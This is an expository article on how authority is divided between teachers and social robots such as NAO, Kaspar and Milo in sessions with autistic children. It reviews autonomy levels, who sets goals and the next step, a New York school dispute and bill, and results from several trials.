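# Dividing Roles Between Teachers and Robots in Special-Needs Classrooms

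## The robots, the children and the adults in a session

A social robot works by talking, gesturing and responding to people, not by handling objects. Researchers began trying social robots with autistic children in the late 1990s, first using small mobile robots and soon humanoid ones, as Wood, Zaraki and colleagues recount in *Developing Kaspar* (2019). Some schools and clinics now use social robots in sessions, which are planned periods of teaching or therapy with a child, a robot and at least one adult. The adult is normally the teacher or therapist responsible for the child. How authority and responsibility are divided between that adult and the robot depends a good deal on the child, the number of staff in the room and how much the robot can do by itself.

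### The children and the staff

Autism is a lifelong neurodevelopmental condition, or a family of related conditions, that affects how a person interacts with others and perceives the world. Support needs vary enormously. Some autistic children follow the ordinary curriculum in a mainstream class with a little help, while others speak few words or none, also have an intellectual disability, and need an adult close by for most of the day. Anxiety and attention difficulties are also common. Autism is the main recorded special educational need of about 120,000 children in England, and 28 per cent of them attend special schools, according to *Educators' Views on Using Humanoid Robots With Autistic Learners in Special Education* (Alcorn, Ainger and colleagues, 2019). The pupils in special schools often have more complex needs, and researchers frequently overlook them. A robot that suits a talkative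 ten-year-old may be no use to a child who does not speak, so general statements about "robots for autism" are risky.

Clinical papers mostly use the phrase "children with autism spectrum disorder", or ASD. Alcorn and colleagues write "autistic children", and many autistic adults in Britain prefer that form because it treats autism as part of who a person is rather than as an illness. Some people and families prefer the clinical wording. But autistic people have the best claim to choose how others describe them, and the shorter form is just as accurate.

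A class in an English special school often has five to ten pupils, a highly trained teacher and a team of teaching assistants, who tend to have less specialist training. Speech and language therapists and occupational therapists also contribute. In a therapy clinic, by contrast, a therapist typically sees one child or a small group by appointment, for a fixed course of sessions. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Puglisi, Caprì et al., 2022) describes one such course, a trial in which fourteen children attended ten group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, some with a robot present and some without.

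Staffing limits what the adults can do with a robot. In a classroom, an assistant can hold the robot's tablet while the teacher watches the child, although the other pupils also need attention. A therapist alone with a child must either work the controls during the session or let the robot select some of its actions automatically.

### The robots

Mother Jones counts about a dozen robot models on sale to teachers and families, at prices from $1,000 to $20,000. Only a few of them appear regularly in research.

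NAO is the most common robot. Alabdulkareem, Alhakbani and Al-Nafjan (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism*, found it in eight experimental studies, 32 per cent of their total. It is a plastic humanoid 57 centimetres tall that walks, talks and gestures, with coloured lights in its eyes and a face that does not move. Its French maker, Aldebaran, filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and Maxvision of Shenzhen bought the core assets in July, as Popa reports in *Boston Dynamics spinoff looks to build robots for entertainment* (2026). By then Aldebaran had shipped about 20,000 NAOs. Maxvision's French offshoot, Maxtronics, started in August 2025 to continue development, sales and customer support, so schools that own a NAO can still get support in 2026. The price list on Maxtronics' *NAO robot* page includes the current model, a warranty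 extension, and a yearly licence for activities that run on OpenAI's ChatGPT, some of which staff can create by typing a request.

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire built the first version of Kaspar in 2005. It is about as tall as NAO and sits still, with a deliberately simplified rubber face and touch sensors on its body. The university made twenty of the fifth version, the first that Wood and colleagues considered suitable for teachers, therapists and parents to use without a researcher present. In *Meet Kaspar*, a page from about 2017, the university said its researchers were working to make the robot available to every child who needs it. That does not seem to have happened. In a 2025 call for doctoral students, *Expanding the applicability of the social robot, Kaspar, to diverse user groups*, the university still presents Kaspar as a research platform. More than 500 children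 have worked with it, and a modular version is in development.

Milo is a toddler-sized robot with a moving face, made by the Dallas company RoboKind. It is closely related to Zeno, the Hanson Robotics robot that Puglisi and colleagues review. A Missouri school district spent about $10,000 on one Milo with its curriculum and staff training, according to THE Journal's *Friendly Robot Helps Autistic Kids Practice Social Skills* (2019). An autism school in Ohio uses six RoboKind robots, and its staff run the lessons from tablets, as Business Journal Daily reports in *Potential Development Introduces New Facially-Expressive Assistive Robots*. It is unclear whether RoboKind still sells and supports Milo in 2026.

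QTrobot, from LuxAI in Luxembourg, has a screen for a face and works with tablets. LuxAI lists the version for schools and therapy centres at $3,320 for the devices plus $3,660 a year for the software, and nobody can use the robot without an active subscription.

Terms like these give the supplier some control over the classroom. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, depended on outside servers paid for by its maker, Embodied. The company closed in 2024 after an investor pulled out, as Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), and could no longer pay for the servers. Longreads (2026) quotes a parent who described an autistic child as "devastated". A teacher who builds a year of lessons around such a robot depends on the company staying in business, however much authority the teacher has in the classroom.

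### One exercise, step by step

Much teaching of autistic children, with or without a robot, follows the discrete-trial format. It comes from applied behaviour analysis, a method that builds skills by rewarding small, observable steps. Each short trial follows the same sequence, starting with an instruction from the adult. If the child responds incorrectly or not at all, the adult gives a prompt, which may be a hint, a gesture, an example to copy or a guiding hand. A correct response earns an immediate reward, perhaps praise or a moment with a favourite toy. The next trial starts a few seconds later. Over many trials, the adult withdraws the prompts until the child responds correctly to the instruction alone.

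Suppose a child is learning to greet someone, and a robot gives the instruction by waving and saying hello. The child looks at the robot but does nothing. The teacher, sitting alongside, lifts a hand to show the wave, and the child copies it. The robot plays a tune, and the teacher records the response as correct but prompted. Ten such trials take a few minutes. In the studies of social behaviour tabulated in the review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, sessions last from one to ninety minutes, with most between ten and thirty.

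Sessions are less tidy in practice. The education website Edutopia describes a fourth-grade boy practising with Milo at a school in Florence, South Carolina. His teacher tells him, "Say hi to Milo." He reaches for the robot's hand as it waves, copies the wave, and then repeats the teacher's whole sentence.

Even in an exercise this simple, deciding whether the boy has greeted the robot requires knowing him. He waved correctly, but his words echoed the prompt, which is common in autistic children's speech. A teacher who knows that he rarely speaks might reward the sentence warmly, while one who has heard him echo for months might wait for a plain "hi". A program that only listened for the word "hi" would mark him correct every time.

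### Why anyone uses a robot for this

The reason usually given first for using robots with autistic children is that the children are supposed to find them unusually attractive, so a child who avoids a worksheet or a stranger's face will sit down with a robot. Alcorn and colleagues find some support for this in earlier research, where children were often highly engaged. They also point out that the research is weak, since many studies had fewer than ten children, included only one session per child, and described the participants incompletely. A child's excitement at a first meeting is little evidence of how the child will respond at the twentieth. Puglisi and colleagues also warn that NAO's coloured eyes and QTrobot's tablet may overstimulate some children.

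Of the reasons for using a robot, repetition needs the least proof. RoboKind says that its robot Milo "never gets tired, never gets frustrated, and is always consistent", which is a fair description of recorded speech, since the fortieth "hello" sounds like the first. But it does not follow that forty identical hellos teach greeting better than forty slightly different ones from a person.

That gap matters more for the third reason, predictability. People change their tone, facial expressions and wording all the time, and a robot with a few fixed expressions may be easier to read. The idea is plausible, and the educators whom Alcorn and colleagues interviewed largely shared it, but the researchers list the benefit among claims that still need evidence. Puglisi and colleagues also count it as an advantage that a robot can adapt to each child and to changes in the child over time, but the more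 a robot adapts, the less predictable it is. And when a person controls the robot from out of sight, it is only as consistent as that person.

All three reasons rest on the assumption that children will generalise, meaning that they will use skills learned with the robot with people and in other places. Pamela Rollins, whose centre at the University of Texas at Dallas helped to create Milo's lessons, says on the Callier Center's *Robots4Autism™* page that the goal is for children to interact with humans, not with Milo forever. The University of Hertfordshire cites case studies from a children's hospital in Skopje in which children used skills learned with Kaspar in daily life. However, case studies cannot separate the robot's contribution from that of the adults around it, and Alcorn and colleagues list generalisation, like predictability, as an unproven claim.

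### From remote control to autonomy

Robots in this field usually do not act by themselves. Puglisi and colleagues report that the most common arrangement, with NAO and with other robots, is the Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person operates the robot while the child believes it acts on its own. The adult at the controls chooses every phrase and gesture, so many published accounts of a robot's behaviour with a child describe the operator's decisions.

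A semi-autonomous robot starts some actions itself and leaves the rest to an adult. Kaspar, for instance, can react to touch through its own sensors, while the adult picks the game and triggers other responses by remote control. Supervised autonomy is stricter, because the adult sets the goals and can block any action the robot proposes before the robot carries it out. In full autonomy, the robot tracks the child's behaviour or gaze and responds without anyone's approval, while the adult watches and steps in if something goes wrong.

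Kaspar moved along this range to full autonomy and then partly back. An operator had to control everything the 2005 robot did. Its successor played a fully autonomous game with pairs of children, who took part as its equals, and the players had motion controllers strapped to their arms. After playing with Kaspar, the children collaborated better when they played without it. But Wood and colleagues concluded that full autonomy had "greatly limited" which children could take part. Those with the highest support needs, with whom the team had mostly worked before, needed someone to change the game as it went along, and the fixed set-up ruled that out. Some autistic children also find it uncomfortable to wear sensors. The team returned to partial automation and stayed there because more children could use the robot when an adult could adjust it.

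The range describes how the robot's next action is determined, not how much choice the adult has. In a commercial lesson, for example, a teacher may pick a module on the tablet and start it, but whoever wrote the curriculum chose the wording and the order of steps. The robot is barely autonomous because it plays a script, but the teacher also decides little.

### Four jobs in one phrase

A teacher can be "in charge" of a session with a robot in several ways. Leading the session means setting its goals and deciding what happens next. Operating the robot means choosing its individual actions by remote control. Supervising the robot means watching it choose its own actions, with the power and the duty to stop or change them. Answering for the result means owing the child, the parents and the employer an explanation of what happened, and bearing the consequences if it went badly.

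One adult may do all of these jobs, or they may be split among people who have never met. In a typical Wizard of Oz study, a therapist leads the session and a researcher operates the robot from out of sight. Nobody supervises the robot in the strict sense, because it chooses nothing. Roles are harder to classify in home sessions. In December 2025, the Luxembourg Institute of Health (2025) announced a study of QTrobot with 69 families and described the programme as "robot-led". That description may be accurate if leading means deciding what comes next within a lesson. The robot hardly leads in the sense of setting goals, because LuxAI supplies the curriculum and parents can presumably decide when to start and stop each day.

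The boy in Florence offers an example of how these roles divide. If Milo's software had accepted "Say hi to Milo" as a greeting and praised him for it, on a day when his teacher wanted him to stop echoing, the teacher would have been leading, since the goal was the teacher's. Nobody would have been operating the robot, because the praise came from the program. The teacher would also have been supervising, with perhaps a second to notice the praise and no obvious way to take it back. The boy's parents would ask the teacher, not the person who wrote the rule, if they later wanted to know why he had begun to greet people with "say hi".

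## What it means to lead a session

Leading a session means setting its goals and deciding what happens next in it. "Deciding" needs defining because the child, the teacher and the robot all affect how a session goes. A party decides what happens next if the session could go more than one way and that party's choice determines which way it goes. For example, if a teacher would rather move on to a song but the child gets another greeting trial regardless, the teacher did not decide on that trial, even if the teacher was happy enough to watch it. A robot's "choice" means only that its program selects one action from several.

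Before any session, somebody also has to decide whether to bring the robot into the classroom at all. People who argue about who is "in charge" of classroom robots often confuse this decision with choosing the goals or the next step. A different party can make each of the three decisions. For example, a school board may buy the robot, a speech therapist may choose asking for help as the goal for one child, and the child may use the remote control to pick the next game.

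### Who lets the robot in

The best-documented recent dispute over admitting a robot was at an ordinary high school, where the robot was meant for robotics and technology students. Manno (2026) reported in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* that the school board in Salamanca, New York, approved $57,590 in June 2026 for a seated humanoid called Sally and a matching avatar on students' laptops. Jungco (2026) presented the robot as a teaching assistant in *US Firm's Humanoid Robot Teaching Assistant to Support 500 Students in 2026*. Education Week (2026) reported that the superintendent, Mark Beehler, had found the robot's maker, Realbotix, through a former colleague.

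According to the Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026), the district announced the pilot on 10 July and paused it two weeks later. Parents worried about their children's data. The state teachers' union objected to the maker's sister company, which has a stake in a sex-doll business, and to what it saw as a first step towards replacing teachers. On 24 July the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to the district that she remained concerned, and the district announced the pause within hours. The plan was still on hold a month later, when Norden (2026), in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI*, asked experts whether robots would replace teachers. The board had formally made the decision, but it stood only while the state and the public tolerated it.

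Rosa's letter also raised the question of who leads a session. The district had assured her staff that the robot would not deliver instruction, but a presentation to the board had called it a "tutoring platform". Both descriptions could be true. In Beehler's example, a student who is stuck on an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, asks Sally to explain it. The robot isn't leading here, because the student picks the topic. A tutor that chooses the next exercise is leading, at least in part. Melania Trump proposed such a tutor in March 2026, a humanoid educator called Plato. The American Bazaar quotes her as saying it would adapt in real time to a student's pace, prior knowledge and "even emotional state".

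Other schools have gone ahead, including a San Diego charter school that put two robots into use in 2025 at a cost of $500,000. In New York, though, the union used the Salamanca affair to ask for statewide limits, including "heightened protections" against humanoid robots, according to *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (Gould, 2026). *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly on 2 September, would require schools to adopt policies that stop humanoid robots from acting in an "instructional capacity". The bill defines this as using a robot to "deliver, lead, facilitate, or direct classroom instruction", tutor or support students one to one or in small groups, grade them, or do other teaching work that certified staff ordinarily do.

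The bill makes no exception for special education, and most sessions with an autistic child are one-to-one support. It covers only robots that use AI or machine learning to generate their responses, so it probably wouldn't apply to a NAO that a therapist operates by hand. It probably wouldn't apply to a private clinic either. But a special-needs teacher in a New York public school could lose the option of using an autonomous robot because of a dispute about a robotics class.

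Below the level of the school system, admitting a robot becomes a decision about a school, and then about one child. A school system's technology staff told Arora, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Managing social-educational robotics for students with autism spectrum disorder*, that individual schools make their own technology choices. The special-school staff whom Alcorn and colleagues interviewed expected to consider, for each pupil, whether a robot was appropriate at all.

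### Who sets the goals and the next step

*How to Implement Robots in Interventions for Children with Autism?* (Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues, 2017), a Dutch study, gives the fullest account of how these decisions might be made in a session with an autistic child. The researchers held thirteen focus groups, twelve with professionals and one with autistic adults, and then three workshops in which 22 people designed sessions for the robot Kaspar. The professionals wanted the goals to come from the child's individual plan, which the school or clinic updates regularly. Before each session, the professional would pick the objectives and prepare suitable routines for the robot. During the session, either the professional or the child could hold the remote control. If the child lost interest, the session would stop, and the professionals ruled out trying to persuade the child to continue.

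In this design, the professional is responsible for the goals, within the limits set by the plan. The adult and the child both have turns deciding the next step. A child with the remote control operates the robot and also leads a little by picking the next game.

Arora and colleagues ran sessions in three American high schools, using activities they had written on comfort zones, resolving conflicts and looking for a job. School staff helped to choose the students, using their individual education plans, but the goals of the activities came largely from the university. In the DREAM Project, a European research programme that built a robot for autism therapy, the robot could act by itself for limited periods under a psychotherapist's supervision. Its software sorted the child's behaviour into classes that the therapist had specified. During those periods, the therapist still controlled the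 goals, and the software chose at least some of the next steps.

In a hypothetical session, a robot gives every instruction for twenty minutes. It tells the child to sit, look and copy a wave, and its software chooses each new exercise based on the child's last few responses. The teacher sits by the wall, says nothing, and holds a button that stops the robot.

The button lets the teacher end the session at any point, but not swap the wave for a song, slow the pace or go back a step. If the teacher chose the exercises that morning to suit the child's plan, the teacher set the goals and so partly leads the session, while the software selects the next step. If the goals came with the software, the teacher only supervises. The child has much the same power as this teacher, since a child who walks away also ends the session.

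A teacher can lead a session while staying silent, provided they can redirect it. An experienced teacher who lets an assistant run an activity is still leading the class, because they can step in when needed and say "try the other game". The teacher with the button can't do this. A second button that calls up a different exercise would let the teacher start to lead, provided there is time to press it while the change would still help.

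Whoever decides the next step leads the session, whether or not they do the talking. If the robot speaks but the teacher chooses each instruction from a hidden tablet, the teacher is leading the whole session, even though the child hears exactly what they would hear if the robot were choosing. If the session follows a fixed script that never branches, nobody in the room decides the next step.

### The roles that people propose for robots

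Researchers usually describe a robot's place in a session by giving it a role, commonly teacher, assistant or companion. A teacher leads, an assistant carries out what someone else has decided, and a companion takes part alongside the child. In *Roles and functions of robots in human society*, an early paper on autism therapy, Dautenhahn distinguished a therapeutic playmate, a social mediator and a model social agent, none of which has to lead. A 2013 review by Cabibihan and colleagues found six roles in the research literature, including "personal therapist". Despite the name, a robot in that role need not be leading the session if a person is working the controls.

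In *Roles, strengths and challenges of using robots in interventions for children*, Huijnen's team reports on twelve focus groups in which 70 teachers, therapists and other staff from 22 Dutch organisations watched a demonstration of Kaspar and discussed how they might use it. Six roles came out of the discussions.

| Role | What Kaspar would do | Sessions that raised it (of 12) | Does Kaspar lead? |
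|---|---|---|---|
| Provoker | Attract the child and draw out a first move | 6 | No, the child takes the initiative |
| Reinforcer | Praise a correct response | 7 | No, the professional triggers the praise |
| Trainer | Repeat an exercise and show how to do it | 9 | Only if it chooses when to move on |
| Mediator | Give the child and another person something to share | 8 | Usually not, but it might run a game |
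| Prompter | Tell the child to start the next task | 8 | Only if it judges when a task is finished |
| Diagnostic information provider | React to the child while the professional observes | 4 | No |

The counts show how many groups raised an idea, not how many people liked it. The last column applies the definition of leading to the professionals' descriptions. Most of the answers, including the one for the prompter, depend on how the robot is set up. Many of the children can do each of their tasks but wait for an adult to tell them to start the next one. A teaching assistant imagined Kaspar saying "well done" and sending the child on. If the adult has laid out the tasks in order and presses a key when each is done, Kaspar only announces the adult's decision. If Kaspar uses its sensors and software to detect that the child has finished, it decides when the next task begins, but not which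 task it is.

One autism trainer went further, suggesting that Kaspar "could be the third person taking the lead" when two small children are learning to take turns. Leading here means deciding the next step in a game. The suggestion came up under the mediator role, although the word "mediator" does not imply leading in this sense.

The professionals also had a practical reason for giving some roles to the robot. They often have to train, observe, motivate and correct a child all at once, and they thought this could confuse the child as well as tire the adult. A speech therapist said she normally has to demonstrate an action and tell the child to copy it at the same time. If Kaspar demonstrated the action, she could concentrate on the instruction and would still be leading the session.

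Three autistic adults in a separate group agreed with the six roles and added a seventh, the buddy. In this role, Kaspar might introduce itself as a little bit different, "just like you". One of the men said that such a friend "does not have a teaching role". Nobody in the professional groups had proposed a role defined by not teaching.

### What teachers and pupils want

Between December 2016 and January 2018, Alcorn and colleagues interviewed 31 educators who worked with autistic pupils in England, 14 individually and 17 in three focus groups. They included class teachers, teaching assistants, headteachers, and speech and occupational therapists. Almost none had any experience with robots. The researchers showed them pictures of six humanoid robots and deliberately did not say what the robots could do. The questions on robots took 5 to 12 minutes in the individual interviews and 15 to 18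 minutes in the groups.

The educators could imagine a robot guiding a child through a task, prompting, praising, and responding to what the child did, as long as it served a goal that a teacher had already chosen. One educator said that "the adult always needs to be in control with what's happening". Another, in the same focus group judging by their participant numbers, said that a robot could form part of a group, or "might lead the session or the group". These remarks seem to conflict, but less so if setting goals is separated from deciding the next step in a task. When the educators talked about control, they mostly meant planning and goal-setting, and nobody suggested that a robot might assess children or work out what they needed. They were more relaxed about a robot deciding the next step.

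They also expected to adapt the robot to each pupil. One would program it to converse with a talkative child, and to stay silent and avoid sudden movements with a child who did not speak. None of the 31 mentioned buying ready-made lessons, although companies such as RoboKind were already selling them. One educator, though, doubted that her colleagues would adapt a robot to each child, because many of them ignored the settings for individual children in Wordshark, a dyslexia program. Teachers who leave a robot's settings unchanged can let the manufacturer set the goals without deciding to.

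They were enthusiastic, but with conditions. They wanted a clear purpose for every use, partly because they had seen iPads introduced in class without one and used as toys. One respondent asked for a baseline measurement before the robot came and another afterwards. Most saw the robot as a step towards talking with people, and several feared that a child might become too attached to it. Some also worried that relying on a robot would weaken their own skills. One respondent did not want robots used for anything involving emotions or behaviour management.

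What the educators said about control in these interviews is good evidence of what special-school staff value, but weak evidence of how they would behave with a robot on the table and eight other children in the room. They spent a few minutes describing an imaginary robot. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, asked only about humanoid robots, and steered part of the conversation towards social and emotional skills.

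Arora and colleagues brought two humanoid robots, NAO and the larger Pepper, into schools. They interviewed sixteen autistic students aged 15 to 17 who had taken part in the sessions, and nine of their teachers. Thirteen of the students showed interest in the robots. Two disliked how little their teachers were involved. One said the teacher brought the robot in and left, and university researchers then ran the session: "I miss my teacher's voice." The other met Pepper for the first time with only professors and researchers present, felt intimidated, and walked out. By contrast, a student whose teacher used NAO in class was very happy about it and called robots "our common interests".

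Both unhappy students were with strangers, not alone with a robot, and strangers could upset an autistic teenager with or without a robot in the room. The students also complained that the teacher was absent, but a teacher can be present without leading, like the one by the wall with the button. The researchers used the interviews to form propositions for later testing and did not compare sessions with and without the teacher. Their method, customer discovery, comes from business, and one benefit they aimed to offer was more revenue for robot companies. The quotations are still a good reason not to treat the teacher as someone who only delivers the equipment.

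In a smaller German study, *Insights from Interviews with Teachers and Students*, Schenk, Schiffer and Song (2025) asked teachers directly how they would divide work with a robot. At a booth at a convention of computer-science teachers, eleven teachers placed tasks on a poster with columns for the robot, the teacher, and both together. They were willing to give the robot almost all of the subject content. They kept emotional support and questions of teaching method for themselves, and put individual help in the shared column. The teachers disagreed about motivation, so it ended up with both the robot and the teacher. One teacher would have let the pupils choose. Five pupils, interviewed separately, wanted a robot to find mistakes and answer questions, but one said that it should not do important tasks "because things can go wrong".

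These were ordinary computer-science classes, and giving the robot the content while the teacher keeps the relationship does not carry over well to special-needs classrooms. When an autistic child is learning to greet people or ask for help, the content is itself social and emotional. The teacher would have trouble deciding whether teaching a greeting was the robot's job or their own.

### Must the teacher lead?

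Most of the people in these studies took it for granted that an adult should be in control, and few spelled out why. Their remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. The right next step depends on how this child is at this moment.
2. The teacher can judge that better than the robot can.
3. Whoever can judge it best should decide.
4. The teacher has to answer for the session, and nobody should have to answer for choices that someone else makes.

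So the teacher should lead.

Some teaching deliberately follows rules, so not everything depends on the moment. In the Picture Exchange Communication System, the adult has to follow set steps to teach a child to ask for something by handing over a picture. One educator in Alcorn's study said that people "often get wrong" this kind of training because they get distracted, and expected a robot to do it better. If so, a teacher who improvises may be making mistakes. But somebody still has to notice when a child is too upset to continue or has outgrown the pictures, and the system's rules will not always cover that.

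Whether teachers judge better than robots is a question of fact, and the answer may change. Several educators in Alcorn's study doubted that software could recognise the many ways in which autistic children show feelings, but they were speaking in 2016 to 2018 about robots they had seen only in pictures. The answer also depends on the teacher. One who has known a child for three years is hard to match, but a supply teacher on a first morning may have less information about the child than a robot with records of the last forty sessions. An argument for human leadership based only on ability would fail if robots came to judge better.

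The person best able to judge what a child should do next may be too busy to lead the session. A teacher watching one child's every response cannot help the others, and a slightly worse decision made immediately may serve the child better than a good one made too late. The child could also lead. The professionals in Huijnen's study counted it among Kaspar's strengths that the child takes the initiative and the robot reacts. For a child who spends most of the day following adults' instructions, choosing the next step may be more valuable than getting the best one.

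The point about answering for the session is more convincing, though it supports a weaker conclusion. A headteacher answers to parents for lessons that other people lead. This is fair because the headteacher knows roughly what happens in them and can change it. Similarly, a teacher who answers for a robot session needs a real say over the goals and a practical way to take over the choice of the next step, including doing something else instead of just stopping. (Legal requirements are a separate matter.) The argument does not show that the teacher must choose every step, but it does rule out the arrangement in which a silent teacher has a single button, at least where the goals also came with the software.

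### Who chose the goals

Some critics think this debate should start with whether the goals are right for the child. If the goals are wrong, it matters little whether a teacher or a robot picks the next exercise, and giving the teacher complete control only makes those goals more likely to be met.

Richardson, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2018) made a version of this criticism in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism (DREAM)*, as part of the DREAM project's own ethics work. They argued that robot researchers had relied on a medical view of autism as a lack of social ability, and had then assumed that autistic children would prefer a machine to a person. They proposed starting instead from the idea that autistic children form strong attachments to the people who care for them and are social in a different way. On that view, a session that trains a child to act like other children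 may be treating a difference as a fault.

In *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, Roderick (2024) asks whether robots in behavioural therapy could reproduce practices that disable autistic people. He focuses on imitation because the robot stands between autistic and non-autistic ways of being social. Some practitioners have raised more practical concerns about imitation. One of Alcorn's educators feared that children would learn only one expression for each feeling, and some of Huijnen's professionals feared that children would copy Kaspar so closely that they began to behave like robots.

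Autistic scholars have argued the point about goals most forcefully. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued since 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides are failing to understand. If he is right, a programme that sets goals only for the autistic child treats a shared problem as the child's alone. One of the English educators told Alcorn's team that pupils should learn to respond flexibly to the world and also to "follow somebody else's agenda". Many parents would agree, but an autistic critic would ask whose agenda it was and how following it helped the pupil.

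The criticism applies to some goals more than others. The people in Huijnen's workshops, four of them autistic adults, designed ten sessions for Kaspar. One was meant to help a child have breakfast independently, and another to help a child find peace of mind. Neither seems to demand that the child appear less autistic. A third was meant to teach eye contact, which many autistic people find uncomfortable and which mostly reassures the other person. A teacher could lead all three sessions equally well, so a parent can't judge which ones are worth having by who leads them.

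Teachers don't choose goals alone, either. The child's plan usually reflects the views of parents, therapists and the school, and the child may have had little say in it, especially if the child does not speak. One autistic adult in the Dutch groups suggested that for the first meeting, before anyone had set a goal, the adults should put Kaspar in a room and do nothing. In this person's view, the child would notice the robot and either go to it or not, and a formal introduction would only add anxiety.

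## Which parts of a session can be handed to a robot

A teacher can lead a session without doing everything in it. Delegating a task means handing it over while keeping the right to take it back. A teacher who has a robot wave hello forty times has delegated the waving, provided the teacher can step in and wave instead. If the robot praises a wrong answer, the teacher can take over praising from the next trial, but the child has already heard the praise. Showing a movement is therefore safer to delegate than deciding which answers earn praise, because a bad demonstration wastes a few seconds, while misplaced praise may teach the child a wrong answer.

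In a Wizard of Oz set-up, a hidden person operates the robot, so the teacher has handed the task to that person rather than to a machine. To learn from a study which tasks a robot can take on, a reader needs to know who led the sessions, who ran the robot, what the researchers compared the robot with and what they measured.

### Turn-taking, joint attention and imitation

The first phase of the DREAM project produced separate results for three tasks: turn-taking, imitation and joint attention (looking where another person looks or points). In *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017) used a NAO robot as the child's partner in each task. The sessions followed the discrete-trial format. In the imitation task, for example, the partner made an arm movement for the child to copy.

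The team compared the robot with a human partner in the same role. At turn-taking, the robot did about as well as the human or better, especially with children whose skills were weak at the start. At joint attention, most children performed similarly with both. At imitation, they did worse with the robot even though they looked at it more than at the human, so a child's interest in the robot did not reliably show how well the child did the task. NAO has stiff arms and three-fingered hands, which may make its movements harder to copy.

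Each child had six to eight baseline sessions, then eight sessions with the robot and eight with the human partner, in random order. This alternating design compares children with themselves, which suits a group as varied as autistic children. But learning carries over between sessions. A child who learns to wait for a turn with the robot on Monday brings that skill to the human partner on Tuesday, so the design can show how well a child performs with each partner but not which partner taught the skill.

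In this phase, a person operated the robot remotely, imitating how the team wanted a later, partly autonomous version to behave. A second adult mediated between the child and the partner in both kinds of session. The results therefore support giving a robot the partner's role in a turn-taking game when one person controls it and another sits beside the child.

One DREAM study of joint attention, by David and colleagues, had only five children. According to Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz (2024), in *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood*, each child finished with four extra sessions of whichever treatment had worked better for that child. The children did about equally well with the robot and the human partner, but the robot had to prompt them more, according to the review *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* (2019). Since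 the aim is to withdraw the prompts, the children were further from that goal when working with the robot.

### Fifteen minutes of robot in a longer treatment

*Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch study, is the largest trial here with a randomised comparison. It included 73 children aged three to eight, all of whom could speak at least single words. Pivotal Response Treatment is a behavioural therapy that builds on what the child already wants to do, rewards attempts as well as successes, and trains parents to do the same at home. The researchers randomly assigned 25 children to this treatment, 25 to the same treatment with a NAO robot, and 23 to the clinic's usual care.

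The treatment took twenty weekly sessions, and parent and child attended fourteen of them together. In the robot group, the therapist used NAO for the first 15 minutes of each of these 45-minute joint sessions, triggering its every instruction, prompt and reward while the parent watched. The parent then practised with the child without the robot, as in the other group.

Parents and teachers rated the children's social skills on a questionnaire. When treatment ended, neither set of ratings differed significantly between the three groups. Twelve weeks later, parents in the robot group reported more improvement than parents in the other groups, with an effect size of 0.88 against the same treatment without a robot and 0.87 against usual care. (This effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call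 0.8 large.) The teachers' ratings still showed no difference between the groups.

The parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, so their ratings may partly reflect hope. Clinicians who did not know which group each child was in got mixed results. On a standard observation test for autism, 63.6 per cent of the robot group moved to a lower severity category, compared with 13.6 per cent of the group treated without the robot and 22.2 per cent of the usual-care group. But psychiatrists who rated each child's overall functioning found no significant difference between the groups.

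A bigger problem is that only one of the trial's thirteen therapists, a joint first author of the paper, had learned to run the robot. If this therapist was unusually good, the children would have done well even without NAO. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and call the trial exploratory.

The robot may also have limited how well parents learned the techniques. At the end of treatment, the team scored videos of parents using them with their children. Parents in the robot group carried them out correctly 20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36 per cent in the other treatment group. None reached the 80 per cent standard. The researchers do not blame the robot for the gap, but parents watched instead of practising during its 15 minutes. If a session is meant to train the parent as well as the child, handing part of it to a robot can reduce the parent's practice. Parents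 in the robot group nevertheless saw more improvement in their children, so it is hard to say how much the lost practice mattered.

### Rewards, and where the child looks

Giving the reward looks easy to delegate, since an adult can decide when the child has earned it and have the robot light up or play music. Kostrubiec and Kruck's *Collaborative Research Project* (2020) tested this with working educators in French special-needs centres. The robot was an 18-centimetre ball with a smiling face that rolled, vibrated and changed colour. A second person controlled it from a tablet while the educator taught the child to make requests and take turns. Each child had every lesson twice, once with the robot and once with an ordinary ball.

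The twenty children had severe intellectual disabilities. If a child failed to reach the set standard after five trials of a lesson, the educator had to stop the whole programme for that child. Fifteen children reached the second set of lessons and eight finished it. The main comparisons are based on those eight, who understood speech better than the children who dropped out.

The children responded more happily to the robot's lights and movements than to an educator's praise. They also looked at the robot more than at the educator, but showed no clear preference between the plain ball and the educator. They directed more social behaviour at people, such as pointing something out or touching the educator, when playing with the plain ball than with the robot. This difference was larger for children with more severe autism. The robot's appeal may explain both why it rewarded the children well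 and why it was bad at turning them towards the adult, which makes it a poor fit for a lesson about taking turns with people.

Even so, 87 per cent of the educators who answered the questionnaire wanted to keep using the robot, although 67 per cent said they had been tempted to stop the programme, mostly because of technical problems. Teachers' enthusiasm is a reason to believe they would use a robot, but here it accompanied a result that counted against the robot's main purpose.

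The same shift of attention appears in a whole class. In *Classroom Performance of Students with Autism in Interaction with the NAO Robot*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a NAO in the middle of a Chinese special-school classroom with six pupils aged nine to eleven. The robot called the roll, gave commands and asked about pictures, while a teacher taught alongside it and staff ran it from behind a one-way mirror. Pupils paid attention 67 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in ordinary lessons, and communication related to the lesson rose from 28 to 40 per cent.

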